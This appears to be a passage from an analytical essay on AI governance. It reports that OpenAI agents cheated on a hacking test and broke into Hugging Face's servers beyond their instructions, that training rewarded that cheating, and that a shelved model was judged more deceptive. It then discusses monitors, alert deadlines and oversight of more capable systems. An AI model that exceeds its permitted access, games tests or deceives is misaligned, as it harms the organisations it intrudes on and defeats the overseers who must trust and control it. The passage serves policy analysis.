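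The research model behind most of the attack was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part. The 95% share could partly reflect how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, which is unclear. But OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then rewarded it. This suggests that a system's training matters as well as its capability.

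The same finding is a problem for LeCun's proposal, because nobody at OpenAI meant to reward cheating. His design depends on developers knowing what they have built and giving it the right objective. The July agents pursued their objective of passing a test with great persistence. Built-in limits would help, but someone has to foresee what they should forbid. LeCun can fairly reply that today's language models are not the kind of system he proposes, but his claim remains a prediction until someone builds a highly capable system of that kind.

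Some evidence suggests that AI models become less obedient as they become more capable. OpenAI reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as their abilities have grown. It also judged GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September, more deceptive than its predecessor. But a more capable model can do more damage when it disobeys, even if it disobeys no more often. The July agents may have been no more inclined to cheat than older agents that lacked the ability to break into Hugging Face.

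Scale makes the problem harder whichever side is right. Suppose agents go beyond their instructions in one run in 100 without safeguards, and one in 10,000 with them. A company that carries out a billion runs would still have 100,000 violations. The real number should be much lower, because most runs give an agent far less reason to break the rules than a hacking test does, but a developer needs extremely reliable systems to get it near zero.

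### An order that every company obeys

The agents attacked Hugging Face in July although OpenAI had never wanted them to. They would therefore have broken a rule against AI systems entering other organisations' computers even if every state and company had accepted it. So the sceptics' objection does not depend on governments or companies behaving badly.

For present systems, though, institutions can do a good deal by giving companies more specific orders. A regulator could have required OpenAI to run its monitors during internal tests, to investigate unauthorised internet access when staff first saw it in May, and to tell Australia about the Medicare breach within days. People at OpenAI could have done all of these things but did not. AISI, a public body, likewise admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

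Such orders will work less well if AI systems become much more capable than the people watching them. In the British case, a maintainer rejected the malicious code because he could see what was wrong with it. A superintelligent system might write malicious code that no human could find fault with, which is why Altman and Brockman want monitorability to be the first condition for going further.

People would also have less time to act. In July, the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and overnight gained control of much of its infrastructure. In August, after the attack, OpenAI said that staff who receive one of its most severe alerts should halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the alert that led to the September training pause was one of these, OpenAI missed that deadline by about two hours.
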